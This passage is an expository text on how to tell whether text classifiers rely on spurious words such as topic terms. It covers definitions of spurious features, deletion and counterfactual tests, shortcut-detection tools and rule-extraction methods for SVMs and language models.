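For the Gulf articles, the natural choice of environments would be different years or newspapers. If property news expressed regret only during a slump, IRM could learn to ignore "estat". IRM would help much less with faulty labels. If the same clustering procedure had labelled every year's articles, "estat" could predict the label equally well in all of them, and IRM would treat it as reliable.

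### When is a word illegitimate?

Most people would object to a classifier that recognises regret by the word "estate" but accept one that uses "unfortunately". Researchers disagree about what, if anything, justifies this distinction.

Gardner and colleagues take the strictest view, arguing that in a language-understanding task "all simple correlations between input features and output labels are spurious". A film review can use "amazing" sarcastically or after "not", so a competent reader never decides from that word alone. In their view, no single word should make one label more likely than another. They concede that "amazing" is useful to someone who just wants an accurate sentiment classifier. But they want to know whether a machine understands language, and a test that it can pass by spotting "amazing" doesn't measure that.

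They check individual words with a standard statistical test:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those cases with the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word were uninformative. If 50 of 100 articles with "estate" carry the label and the expected share is 20%, z is 0.3/0.04 = 7.5, far more than chance would produce, so "estate" counts as spurious. "Unfortunately" and even "regret" itself would count as spurious for the same reason. This standard rules out the emotion rules, but it would also rule out a rule that tested for "regret" alone, so it can't identify what is wrong with "estate" in particular.

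Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that we should distinguish whether a word predicts the label from whether changing the word would change the label. In his example, reviewers like pizza more than sushi, and the share of pizza reviews that are positive is (1 + α)/2, or 80% when α = 0.6. The word "pizza" therefore predicts a positive review. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the review positive, while replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" makes it negative.

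A word can also affect the label without predicting it. Suppose half of all positive reviews say something "wasn't disappointing", and half of all negative ones say it "wasn't delicious". "Delicious" then occurs equally often with both labels and predicts nothing, although changing it still reverses the meaning. For no word in the example to predict the label, α must be zero and people must negate exactly half of their positive statements and half of their negative ones. Real language rarely meets these conditions. Eisenstein concludes that researchers should worry about words that predict the label even though changing them would not affect it.

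On this view, "regret" expresses the labelled concept in "Estate agents regret that supplies of new estates outstrip demand", while "estate" only indicates the topic. The sentence still expresses regret if we replace the property words with words about ships, but not if we replace "regret" with "celebrate".

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn the same idea into two probabilities:

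- **Probability of necessity**: among texts that contain the word and have the label, how likely the label is to change if another suitable word replaces it.
- **Probability of sufficiency**: among texts that have neither the word nor the label, how likely the label is to appear if someone adds the word.

A film title such as "Titanic" scores about zero on both necessity and sufficiency for positive sentiment, so it is irrelevant. "Not" often has high necessity but low sufficiency. A classifier has to use "not", and goes wrong only if it ignores the surrounding words. Joshi and colleagues therefore reject the claim that any reliance on a single word is a fault. In their experiments, removing information about necessary words from a model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance.

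As with "Titanic", replacing or adding "estate" should not normally change whether an article expresses regret. Deleting "estate" from the vocabulary would be harmless in principle, but "real" and "dubai" might take its place, as the names of frequent posters did in the newsgroup data.

"Regret" can have low necessity even though it expresses the labelled concept. If an article also contains "unfortunately" and "disappointed", replacing "regret" leaves the article regretful. "Regret" differs from "estate" in its sufficiency, because adding "the company regrets" to a neutral report usually introduces regret.

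The causal tests also depend on how the labelled concept is defined. If "regret" means what readers feel rather than what the article expresses, changing the article's subject can change the correct label. Joshi and colleagues note that even "Titanic" can matter in some contexts, for instance when a reviewer puts another film on its level.

In the emotion study, the causal tests could have opposite results for the label and the concept. Replacing "estate" throughout an article could have moved the article into another cluster, and so changed its label, without making it less regretful. "Estate" might then pass as a necessary word when judged by the labels in the data. It would fail only if a person judged whether the altered article still expresses regret. Eisenstein argues that any meaningful definition of a spurious word requires such knowledge of the subject and the language.

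## How can one test which words a classifier relies on?

An experiment can show whether an SVM relies on the word "estate", though people have to judge whether the word expresses regret. The experiment requires either the SVM's weights or its outputs on texts altered or chosen for the test. Reading the weights takes the least effort, but altered texts can also show whether the SVM responds to regret at all.

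### Reading the weights

In a linear SVM, each word adds its weight times its frequency, w_j x_j, to the score. Setting a word's frequency to zero while keeping the others fixed changes the score by that amount. The score therefore relies on all the words with non-zero weights, and only those. The weights alone don't determine which words decide an article's label, because that also depends on the rest of the article. An SVM that first maps the frequencies into another space has no single weight for each word.

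A large weight doesn't necessarily mean that a word is typical of the class. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a feature with no statistical link to the class can get a large weight if it helps the model correct another feature.

Suppose a newspaper prints the notice "We regret the error" at the bottom of half its articles, regardless of topic. The table shows how often two words occur in four articles.

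| Article | "regret" | "error" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses regret, no notice | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expresses regret, with notice | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No regret, no notice | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| No regret, with notice | 1 | 1 | −1 |

"Error" occurs in half of the regretful articles and half of the others, so it predicts nothing on its own. But "regret" alone can't separate the first article from the last, since both contain it once. The SVM's margin is widest with a weight of +2 on "regret", −2 on "error" and b = −1, which gives the scores in the last column. The weight on "error" is as large as the one on "regret", but it only cancels out the "regret" in the notice, so it doesn't mean that articles about errors express no regret.

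*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls such features suppressor variables and gives a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may still have to adjust the reading for age.

A common remedy replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. The brain-imaging study *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses this method and calls it the "Haufe transformation". In the newspaper example, the covariance with the score is 0.5 for "regret" and 0 for the misleading feature, "error", which therefore drops out.

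However, a word's covariance with the score does not show whether the classifier relies on that word. This SVM does rely on "error", because without that word the last article would score +1 and get the label "regret". Conversely, a word with a weight of zero can have a high covariance with the score just because it occurs with words that have nonzero weights, as "estate" did with "slump". A covariance can thus mislead in the same way as an extracted rule. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes two meanings of importance: influence on the model's decision, which is reliance, and a statistical relation to the target.

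Weights also give a poor overview of a large classifier. Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, trained a linear SVM to recognise adult content, using 25,706 web pages with 73,730 different words. The words with the largest weights for adult content were "welcome", "enter" and "adult". The top 700 words did not include "porn", and it took more than 2,000 words to account for half of the adult classifications they examined.

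### Deleting words

Extracting rules didn't help Martens and Provost much either. A decision tree grown on the SVM's labels needed 327 nodes to reach a fidelity of 87%. They therefore explained one decision at a time, by looking for a *minimal* set of words: removing the whole set from the page changes the label, but removing only part of it does not. Their search works as follows:

1. Remove each word on its own and record any whose removal changes the label.
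2. Among the sets that didn't change it, take the one whose removal moved the score furthest towards the other label.
3. Add each remaining word to that set in turn, and record the enlarged sets that change the label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to a fixed number of times, skipping any set that contains one already recorded.

Suppose an article gets 0.4 from "estate", 0.3 from "Dubai", 0.2 from "unfortunately" and 0.1 from "supplies", with b = −0.45. Its score is 0.55. Deleting any one word leaves the label unchanged, because even without "estate", which makes the largest contribution, the score is 0.15. Deleting "Dubai" as well lowers the score to −0.15 and changes the label, so "estate" and "Dubai" form a minimal set.

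For a linear SVM, the first set found this way is always as small as possible, because the search removes the words with the largest contributions first. If removing the top k − 1 words doesn't bring the score below zero, removing any other k − 1 words can't either, since together they contribute no more. This guarantee doesn't hold for non-linear models, although an extra search for smaller sets shortened fewer than 1% of the explanations.

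A text often has several minimal sets. In the example, "estate" and "unfortunately" form another, and so do "Dubai", "unfortunately" and "supplies". Someone who stopped at the first set would see only property words and conclude that the classifier detects topic, although "unfortunately" also contributes to the decision.

Martens and Provost explained 84% of the linear SVM's adult classifications with sets of at most 30 words. The smallest set for a page averaged 15.1 words. The sets differed greatly from page to page, and those for 100 pages, with up to ten sets each, contained 810 different words, some of them Spanish. A short rule list could hardly have covered such variety.

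The most useful word sets came from pages where the SVM disagreed with the human label. The SVM classed one harmless page as adult because of the words "searches" and "airline". For other supposed false alarms, the sets were full of sexual terms, so the SVM was probably right and the human label wrong. Someone who reads the results of a reliance test can therefore also find faulty labels.

Martens and Provost found similar cases in newsgroup messages. One SVM assigned a medical message about organ donation to the group of "alternative" topics, which included atheism. Deleting the stem "atheist" reversed the decision, and so did deleting "god" and "believ" together. Other such sets of stems contained "unm" and "umd", which look like fragments of university addresses and suggest that the SVM had memorised incidental details of its training data.

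The search starts from a positive label, so it can't explain why the emotion SVM missed some regretful articles. The same procedure can be reversed, removing words until a negative label turns positive. For all 46 adult pages that the web SVM had missed, Martens and Provost found words that had outweighed the evidence of adult content. On one page, these words were "watch" and "bikini". But if a missed article contains no evidence of regret that the emotion SVM can use, deleting words can't reveal what the SVM failed to recognise.

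Deletion can also miss words that have the same effect on the prediction. Removing just one of them may change nothing, as with "slump", "glut" and "vacant" in the earlier example, so a ranking based on single deletions would suggest that none of the three mattered. Searching for sets of words solves this problem.

The result can also depend on how one deletes. In "Estate agents regret that supplies of new estates outstrip demand", setting the frequency of "estat" to zero lowered the first invented SVM's score to −0.1 and changed the label. Suppose someone instead strikes out "estate" and "estates" and runs the preprocessing again. Six words remain, each with a frequency of 1/6 rather than 1/8, so "suppli" and "regret" now contribute more:

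2 × 1/6 + 2 × 1/6 − 0.6 = 0.07

The label is still "regret". The first procedure measures reliance as defined here. The second also changes the frequencies of all the other words, so it mixes the effect of removing one word with the effect of shortening the text.

Deleting words can leave texts that nobody would write, such as "agents regret that supplies of new outstrip demand". A bag-of-words SVM ignores word order, so the broken grammar doesn't affect its score. A neural network that processes words in order might respond to the broken grammar, and the change in its score would then reflect how it handles damaged sentences rather than which words it relies on in normal ones.

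### Changing the concept and keeping the topic

Rewriting avoids broken sentences and allows a more direct test, in which one reverses the labelled concept, leaves everything else alone and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes to match. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, did this with film reviews. They asked online workers to turn positive reviews into negative ones and vice versa, keeping each review coherent and changing no more than necessary. For example, a review of a horror film would still describe a horror film, but "captivating" might become "mind numbing".

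Kaushik and colleagues checked the revisions by hand and rejected about 2%. They then trained several classifiers, including an SVM (a linear model on a bag of words), and tested them on 488 original reviews and their revised versions. The table shows the accuracy of the SVM and of BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of other text.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
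|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| About 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| About 3,400, half of them revised | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The SVM trained on original reviews did little better than guessing on revised ones, but it still made some use of opinions. A classifier that relied only on the subject would give both versions of a review the same label, which would be right for exactly one of them. Its accuracies on the originals and the revisions would add up to 100% (80% and 20%, for example), whereas the SVM's add up to 131%.

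We can narrow this down. If a is the share of pairs in which the SVM got both versions right, the share in which it gave both the same label is

(0.80 − a) + (0.51 − a) = 1.31 − 2a

Since a must lie between 0.31 and 0.51, reversing the opinion left the SVM's label unchanged in 29% to 69% of the pairs.

Part of the reason is that some of the words with large weights were words like "romantic", which counted towards a positive review, and "horror", which counted towards a negative one. The workers seldom had reason to edit these words when they changed a review's opinion. In another experiment, Kaushik and colleagues removed the edited passages from the training reviews. An SVM trained on the remainder still labelled 57.8% of complete original reviews correctly, so the unedited text carried some information about the label.

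But the fall from 80% to 51% measures more than reliance on topic. Workers often reversed an opinion in ways that a bag of words captures badly, such as adding "supposed to be" before a word of praise, putting a description in sarcastic quotation marks or changing a rating from three stars to eight. An SVM with no weight on "horror" could also fail on these reviews because it had never learned such expressions. The revised reviews also differed enough from the originals that an SVM trained to tell them apart succeeded 67.4% of the time. To separate reliance on topic from the effect of unfamiliar wording, one also has to change the topic while keeping the opinion.

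Revised reviews can also be used for training, as in the last row of the table. Each horror film then appears with both labels, so the word "horror" no longer helps predict the label. The SVM trained with revised reviews also scored higher on other kinds of text than the one trained on 3,400 original reviews, with 87.6% versus 81.8% on Yelp reviews and 66.5% versus 61.2% on tweets.

### Texts in which cue and label conflict

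Rewriting thousands of reviews is expensive. Kaushik and colleagues spent $10,778 on their film reviews and a second collection of sentence pairs. A cheaper first step is to search existing texts for ones where a suspected cue points to the wrong label.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, built a program that starts with this step and then uses language models to do the rewriting. It first has a language model propose cues, each written as a small test that a computer can run, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It keeps cues that predict a label in one part of the training data and again in another. To screen a cue for a label, it calculates

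r_present = P(the classifier gives the label | the cue is present and the label is wrong)

and compares this with the rate at which the classifier gives the label when the cue is absent. A classifier that relies on the cue should make more of these mistakes when the cue is there.

In a collection of 1,000 business articles, suppose 80 mention "estate" and express no regret, and 720 do neither. If the SVM labels 24 of the 80 and 36 of the 720 as regretful, the rates are 30% and 5%. Chance would hardly ever produce such a difference, since the test statistic is

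z = (0.30 − 0.05) / √(0.075 × 0.925 × (1/80 + 1/720)) = 8.1

where 0.075 is the rate for all 800 articles.

This screening requires no new texts, but it can blame the wrong word, such as "estate" when the SVM relies on "slump". The program therefore goes on to a second check:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, rewrites a text so that the cue disappears but the correct label stays the same.
2. The program runs the cue's own test to confirm that it has gone.
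3. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the label still fits, and sends the text back for another attempt if it doesn't.
4. The program measures how far the classifier's probability for the label has changed.

A cue passes if removing it lowers the probability by more than three percentage points on average and the change is statistically significant. A reader checked 100 accepted rewrites and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 properly removed the cue.

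Ravuru and Srivastava applied both steps to BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All ten cues passed the screening on both models. Nine passed the second check on BERT but only six did on RoBERTa, so screening alone would have considerably overstated RoBERTa's reliance on the cues. The table lists four of the ten. The odds ratio is how many times higher the odds of the label are when the cue is present.

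| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Texts compared | Change in BERT's probability | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | follows | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 points | both |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradicts | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 points | both |
| "There" or a form of "be" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | contradicts | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 points | BERT |
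| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradicts | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 points | neither |

The last cue predicted its label best but failed on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The point is sound, but this cue is a weak example. Removing it lowered BERT's probability more than removing the third cue did, and the third cue passed. The results differ because only 27 texts were available for the last cue, too few to reliably detect an effect of this size, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge.

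A successful rewrite can also remove less than it seems to. One original sentence denied that certain temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". The rewrite uses "cannot" and "unknown" instead. The computer test for negation counts the negation as removed because neither word is on its list, but the sentence is as negative as before. When a text contains several cues, the program removes them together, so the measured change is an upper limit on the effect of each cue.

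In film reviews, words such as "stupid" and "superb" predicted the label strongly, but none of the 13 word groups that could be tested passed the second check on BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since these words express the opinion itself. BERT may still use them. The rewriter had to preserve the opinion, so it would tend to replace "superb" with other praise, and a model that recognises praise in many forms should give the same answer. A bag-of-words SVM with a large weight on "superb" and none on its replacement could fail the same test.

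In online comments, by contrast, removing insults such as "idiot" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 percentage points, and removing religious terms lowered it by 43.0. The program lists both as shortcuts. Most people would accept a classifier's reliance on insults and object to its reliance on religious terms, so the check can show that a classifier depends on certain words, but not whether there is a concept gap.

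This method would probably not have found the problem in the emotion study on its own. Ravuru and Srivastava note that a topic can't be written as a simple test of the text, so their program can't detect topic shortcuts directly. Someone who already suspected that property news was the shortcut could still write a test for the word "estate" and run it through both steps.

### Planting a shortcut

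We usually don't know which words a real classifier relies on, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation is right. One solution is to create a classifier for which we do know. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) proposes this as a test for methods that highlight the most important words in a text.

One can insert an artificial cue into the training texts so that it predicts the label, train a classifier on them, and confirm that its answers follow the cue. A good explanation method should then rank the cue near the top. In a comparison of many versions of four popular highlighting methods on text classifiers, versions that earlier work had dismissed as inferior could do better at finding shortcuts than those it had recommended. Sensible-looking highlights are a poor basis for choosing a method, because a method can highlight "terrible" in a negative review even if the classifier relied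 on something else.

One could test rule extraction the same way, and the procedure in the emotion study would probably have failed. Suppose someone adds the invented word "zorvex" once to every article with the target label, about a quarter of the 914. An SVM could then recognise the label from that word alone. But "zorvex" would occur only about 230 times, too rarely to be among the 200 stems that See5 received. The rules would therefore have to use other stems, perhaps "estat" and "suppli", even if the SVM relied only on "zorvex".

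Passing would be weaker evidence than failing, because a single word that perfectly predicts the label is easy to find, while a real topic is spread across dozens of words, each only loosely tied to the label. The test also evaluates only the explanation method, so it doesn't show what the original SVM learned from the original articles.

### A design for the emotion SVM

To find out whether the emotion SVM recognised regret or property news, one needs articles in which the two come apart. Besides property articles, suppose we use articles about shipping, and for each subject we have some articles that express regret and some that don't. Each group of four can come from one original. Shortened to a sentence each, they might read:

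- **Property, regret**: "Developers are disappointed that supplies of new estates exceed demand."
- **Property, no regret**: "Developers report that supplies of new estates exceed demand."
- **Shipping, regret**: "Shipowners are disappointed that supplies of new tankers exceed demand."
- **Shipping, no regret**: "Shipowners report that supplies of new tankers exceed demand."

All the property articles must contain enough of "estat" and a form of "supply" or "close", or the four printed rules will label every article "other emotion". The shipping articles should mention supplies too, so that only the subject changes. They must express regret without the stem "regret", which the researchers had deleted, and in varied ways, so that the result doesn't depend on the single word "disappointed". Readers who don't know the test's purpose should then judge which articles express regret.

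The table shows the outputs that three possible SVMs would give, with their scores in brackets. The topic detector gives 1 point for property, the emotion detector gives 1 point for regret, and the mixture gives 0.6 for each. All three have b = −0.5.

| Article | Topic detector | Emotion detector | Mixture | The four rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property, regret | target (0.5) | target (0.5) | target (0.7) | target |
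| Property, no regret | target (0.5) | other (−0.5) | target (0.1) | target |
| Shipping, regret | other (−0.5) | target (0.5) | target (0.1) | other |
| Shipping, no regret | other (−0.5) | other (−0.5) | other (−0.5) | other |

Comparing the SVM with the rules tests for a surrogate gap, and comparing it with the readers' judgements tests for a concept gap. With equal numbers of all four kinds of article, the results would be:

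| If the SVM is a ... | Agreement with the rules | Agreement with the readers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| topic detector | 100% | 50% | concept gap |
| emotion detector | 50% | 100% | surrogate gap |
| mixture | 75% | 75% | both |

An ordinary sample of news could hide these differences. For example, it might contain 190 property articles with regret and 10 without, and 10 shipping articles with regret and 790 without. The rules would then agree with the topic detector on all 1,000 articles, with the mixture on 990 and with the emotion detector on 980, so fidelity would be at least 98% in each case.

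Labels alone can still miss a mixture. An SVM that gave 0.8 for property and 0.3 for regret, again with b = −0.5, would produce the same four labels as the topic detector. The scores show the difference. Let s be the average score for each kind of article, with P for property, S for shipping, R for regret and N for no regret. Then

effect of topic = [(s_PR − s_SR) + (s_PN − s_SN)] / 2

effect of regret = [(s_PR − s_PN) + (s_SR − s_SN)] / 2

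For this SVM, the effects are 0.8 and 0.3. The scores would also help if the emotion SVM labelled hardly any of the new articles positive, which is quite possible, since it labelled only eight of the 120 in set B positive.

A real SVM would not give such clean results. The emotion SVM missed three in ten articles with the target label even in cross-validation, so an emotion detector of this quality might find only 70% of regretful articles on either subject. The test is still whether the rate changes with the subject, the emotion or both. With 50 articles of each kind, the standard error of each rate is at most √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 7 percentage points. This is precise enough to recognise an SVM that responds almost entirely to subject or to emotion, but detecting a weak mixture of the two would require more articles or the SVM's scores.

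The classifier may also give weight to shipping words, so a difference between property and shipping does not necessarily come from the property words. Repeating the test with a third subject, such as banking, would show whether property is the exception.

One kind of surrogate gap can remain even when the rules agree perfectly with a topic detector, because the two may rely on different words. The SVM might recognise property news by "mortgage" and "tenant", while the rules use the stem "estat". One could test this by replacing "estates" with "apartments" in the property articles. The rules would then switch to "other emotion", and if the SVM's scores did not change, it had not been relying on "estat".

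## Can better rules close the gap?

If a test shows that the emotion SVM recognises property news by "mortgage" and "tenant", while the rules test for "estat", the rules need replacing. Researchers have proposed several kinds of better rule, some with richer conditions and some with conditions taken from the classifier. One proposal trains a new SVM that uses rules as its features. Most of the others leave the classifier unchanged, so they can narrow only the surrogate gap, and some don't narrow that either.

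### Word pairs and phrases

Diederich proposed using pairs of words as conditions to give each word some context. In the emotion rules, it was unclear from "suppli" whether the articles were about oil or housing. A condition on "oil supplies" would have made clear that they were about oil.

For a bag-of-words SVM, however, rules that test for pairs of adjacent words can widen the surrogate gap. "Oil supplies rise as housing demand falls" and "housing supplies rise as oil demand falls" contain the same words, so the SVM gives them the same score. A rule that tests for "oil supplies" is easier to read, but it can label the two sentences differently because it depends on word order and the SVM does not.

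Phrases are better suited to networks that read words in order. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020), in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, extracted rules from such networks using skipgrams, sequences of one to four words that may leave out up to two words in between. The skipgram "no infection" therefore also matches "no signs of infection". Their method has four steps:

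1. Estimate how strongly each word in a document pushes the network towards its prediction, using the gradient (the rate at which the output changes as the word's numerical representation changes).
2. Average these values over the words in each skipgram, and keep the 5,000 skipgrams with the highest total importance in the training data.
3. Sort each skipgram's importance in a document into five levels, from strongly negative to strongly positive, with zero if the skipgram is absent.
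4. Fit a rule learner to these levels and the network's labels.

Sushil and colleagues tested the method on artificial medical notes assembled from real hospital sentences. They labelled a note "septic" if it mentioned an infection and at least two signs of inflammation, none of them negated. The table shows the results for their most accurate network. Fidelity is the average F1 over the two labels, treating the network's predictions as correct.

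| Conditions in the rules | Fidelity | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of frequent skipgrams | 75.7% | 63 |
| Importance of skipgrams | 98.9% | 32 |
| Importance of single words | 98.8% | 23 |

Almost all of the gain came from the gradients. Phrases raised fidelity by only 0.1 percentage points, and by at most one point in the other three networks. They did make the rules easier to understand, since "no infection" shows what the "no" refers to.

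Gradients bring the rules closer to the network because the conditions describe what it responded to. But nobody can apply such a rule without first running the network. The importance levels also refer to the class the network predicted, so they can reveal part of that prediction. The 98.9% fidelity is therefore not directly comparable with that of rules that use only the text.

### Groups of related words

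Ramon and colleagues share the concern about single words out of context. The conditions in their rules use groups of related words, which they call metafeatures. To form the groups, they take a table with a row for each document and a column for each word, and approximate it by the product of two smaller tables. One gives the strength of each group in each document, and the other gives the strength of each word in each group. They assign each word to the group where it is strongest. A document's value for a group then depends on the share of its words that belong to that group.

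Rules about groups of words suit linear classifiers, which spread their weight over many words. If an SVM gives equal weight to "slump", "glut" and "vacant", a rule about the whole group describes it better than a rule about "slump" alone. This narrows the surrogate gap, provided that the words in the group have similar weights. But the method groups words that occur in the same documents, regardless of their weights in the classifier. If the group includes "estate", whose weight is zero, an article that contains no other word from the group can satisfy the rule even though "estate" doesn't affect the SVM's score.

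Ramon and colleagues extracted rules from logistic regression models on nine data sets, with at most five conditions per rule. Using groups raised fidelity by 6.05 percentage points on average. Most of that gain came from behavioural data, such as which Facebook pages people liked. The table gives the results for the two text collections.

| | Airline tweets | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| Target label | positive opinion | about atheism |
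| Fidelity with single words | 90.53% | 96.38% |
| Fidelity with groups | 90.79% | 96.11% |
| Skill with single words | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Skill with groups | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Stability with single words | 33.1% | 26.5% |
| Stability with groups | 17.7% | 15.8% |

The skill scores are estimates. Ramon and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it gives the target label as often as that label occurs in the training data, about 16% of the time for the tweets and 4% for the posts. A constant rule that never gives the target label would therefore match the models on about 84% of tweets and 96% of posts.

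*Stability* is the average overlap between the conditions in rule sets extracted from ten resampled versions of the training data. With groups, two rule sets for the tweets typically shared less than a fifth of their conditions. Part of this instability comes from re-forming the groups for each sample, and the rules were more stable when the groups were kept fixed. Even so, on text the groups made little difference to fidelity and made the explanation depend more on which documents were in the sample.

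Grouping words could also make the emotion rules more misleading. Words that occur in the same documents often share a topic, so "disappointed" might join a group of property words if it appeared mostly in property news. If an SVM relied on "disappointed", the rule extracted from it would then be about property.

### An SVM whose features are rules

Another approach is to build the classifier so that its parameters correspond to rules. Polato and Aiolli (2018), in *Boolean kernels for rule based interpretation of Support Vector Machines*, trained SVMs whose features are logical formulas such as "(estat and suppli) or regret". Each formula joins several conditions with "or", and each condition requires one or more inputs to be present.

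There are far too many formulas to list. A vocabulary of 6,484 stems has about 21 million pairs alone. A *kernel* avoids the list by directly calculating how many formulas are true of both articles being compared. For example, two articles with four stems in common share 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs.

The trained SVM has a weight for every formula, which anyone can calculate from the support vectors:

w_f = (sum of αᵢ over positive support vectors that satisfy f) − (sum of αᵢ over negative support vectors that satisfy f)

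Here αᵢ is the influence training assigned to support vector i. If the positive support vectors that satisfy a formula have a total influence of 3 and the negative ones 0.5, the formula's weight is 2.5. Polato and Aiolli search for the formula with the largest weight using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best formulas found so far.

They tested this on nine small data sets where they knew the formula behind the labels. The extracted formula matched the SVM on 94.2% to 100% of test cases. On one data set, the formula was always right and the SVM was right 95.07% of the time, so fidelity was also 95.07%. Every disagreement was an SVM error that the formula did not reproduce.

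Polato and Aiolli explain that the SVM decides by a "weighted committee" of formulas. Some of the more general formulas also get substantial weight and sometimes cause errors. The formula with the largest weight is a real part of the SVM, while an ordinary surrogate's rules may not be, but it is only one of the formulas behind each decision. The method also requires training a new SVM with this kernel, so it could not have explained the existing emotion SVM.

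### Conditions that guarantee a decision

An *abductive explanation* is a stronger kind of explanation. It is a set of features whose values guarantee the classifier's label whatever values the other features take, and removing any feature from the set breaks that guarantee.

Take the earlier article that got 0.4 from "estate", 0.3 from "Dubai", 0.2 from "unfortunately" and 0.1 from "supplies", with b = −0.45. Suppose someone may delete any words outside a chosen set. In the worst case, they delete every word that helps the current label and keep every word that counts against it:

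worst score = b + (contributions of the chosen words) + (negative contributions of the other words)

"Estate" and "Dubai" guarantee the label, since 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.45 = 0.25 is still positive. Neither does so alone.

Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, find such sets by starting with all the words and trying to drop them one at a time. The order affects the result. In the example, someone who tries to drop "supplies" first and "estate" last ends with "estate" and "Dubai". Someone who tries "estate" first can drop it, because the other words still give 0.15, and ends with "Dubai" and "unfortunately". Both sets carry a valid guarantee, but the second omits "estate", the word that contributes most to the score. This contradicts Cavalcante and Rocha's claim that minimality identifies the inputs the model relies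 on.

Their guarantee also covers only deletions. If someone adds a word worth −0.3 to a text containing only "estate" and "Dubai", the score falls to −0.05 and the label changes. To rule this out, the explanation would also have to list many words that must be absent, and such lists can get long, as they do in Bologna and Hayashi's film-review rules.

*Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025) gives a weaker guarantee for SVMs and neural networks. It builds the explanation of one input by repeatedly adding the condition that most increases fidelity on the training examples, then combines many such explanations into a global rule set. A rule can match the classifier on every training example and still fail to match it on an input outside that set.

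### From one decision to the whole classifier

An abductive explanation applies to only one document, but readers want a short account of the whole classifier. Cavalcante and Rocha tried to build such an account for a linear classifier that labels scientific papers by adding up word weights from each paper and from papers up to two citation links away. They computed an explanation for every paper, then trained a decision tree to predict the classifier's labels. Each condition in the tree tests whether a certain word is in the paper's explanation, and at what citation distance.

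On Cora, a collection of 2,708 papers in seven subjects, the tree produced 77 rules with a fidelity of 90.7%. On a second collection, Citeseer, it produced 72 rules with a fidelity of 83.5%. A rival method produced 318 rules on Cora and 445 on Citeseer, with lower fidelity on both.

This step does not preserve the guarantee. Cavalcante and Rocha state that the global rules "carry no explicit sufficiency certificate". The fidelity scores show that the rules sometimes disagree with the classifier, which could not happen if they guaranteed its label.

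The conditions also depend on the decision they are supposed to explain. With two labels, a word with a positive weight can belong to an explanation of "regret" but never to one of "other", because it doesn't help guarantee "other". A condition such as "estate belongs to the explanation" therefore reveals the label. The problem is milder with seven subjects, but someone still has to run the classifier before using the rules.

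Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, keep a guarantee but weaken what it promises. They look for a small set K of features that largely determines the classifier's label on average. To measure this, draw a random input x, then a second random input z that has the same values as x for the features in K. The *relevance* of K is

P(f(x) = f(z))

where f is the classifier. A relevance of 1 means that the features in K always settle the label. Their algorithm queries the classifier on many inputs and, with a chosen probability, returns a set whose relevance is within a chosen margin of the best possible.

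All features are independent in the random inputs. This is unrealistic for text, but it helps to expose a surrogate gap by separating the word the classifier uses from the word that accompanies it. In the first news sample, the classifier flagged articles with "slump", and "estate" nearly always appeared alongside it. If z comes from the real articles, "estate" has a relevance of 96%. If the two words are independent and each occurs in 20% of articles, the relevance of "estate" falls to 0.2² + 0.8² = 68%, the same as with no features known, while "slump" still has a relevance of 100%.

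The result is a list of features without if-then rules. For a neural network trained on records used to study COMPAS, the best three features were whether a defendant was over 31, whether they were under 25, and whether they had more than two prior offences. Their relevance was 86.2%, but the list doesn't show which combinations lead to which prediction.

Koriche and Bounia tested the algorithm on nine data sets with 8 to 20 features. The algorithm found the best possible set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for a method that adds one feature at a time. With 20 features and sets of five, a run took up to 41 minutes. With about 60 features, far fewer than the emotion SVM's 6,484, a run took several hours, and the guarantee became trivial because the allowed margin was larger than any gain a set could achieve.

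### Reading a language model's internal states

The conditions so far have mostly been about words in the text. A modern language model can recognise an insult or a complaint without needing any particular word, so a short rule about words may miss most of what the model does. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds rules from the model's internal states instead.

A language model passes a text through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every position in the text, and the model turns the last layer's numbers into scores for the words in its vocabulary. J-Miner applies a similar translation to earlier layers:

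r = U · Norm(J · h)

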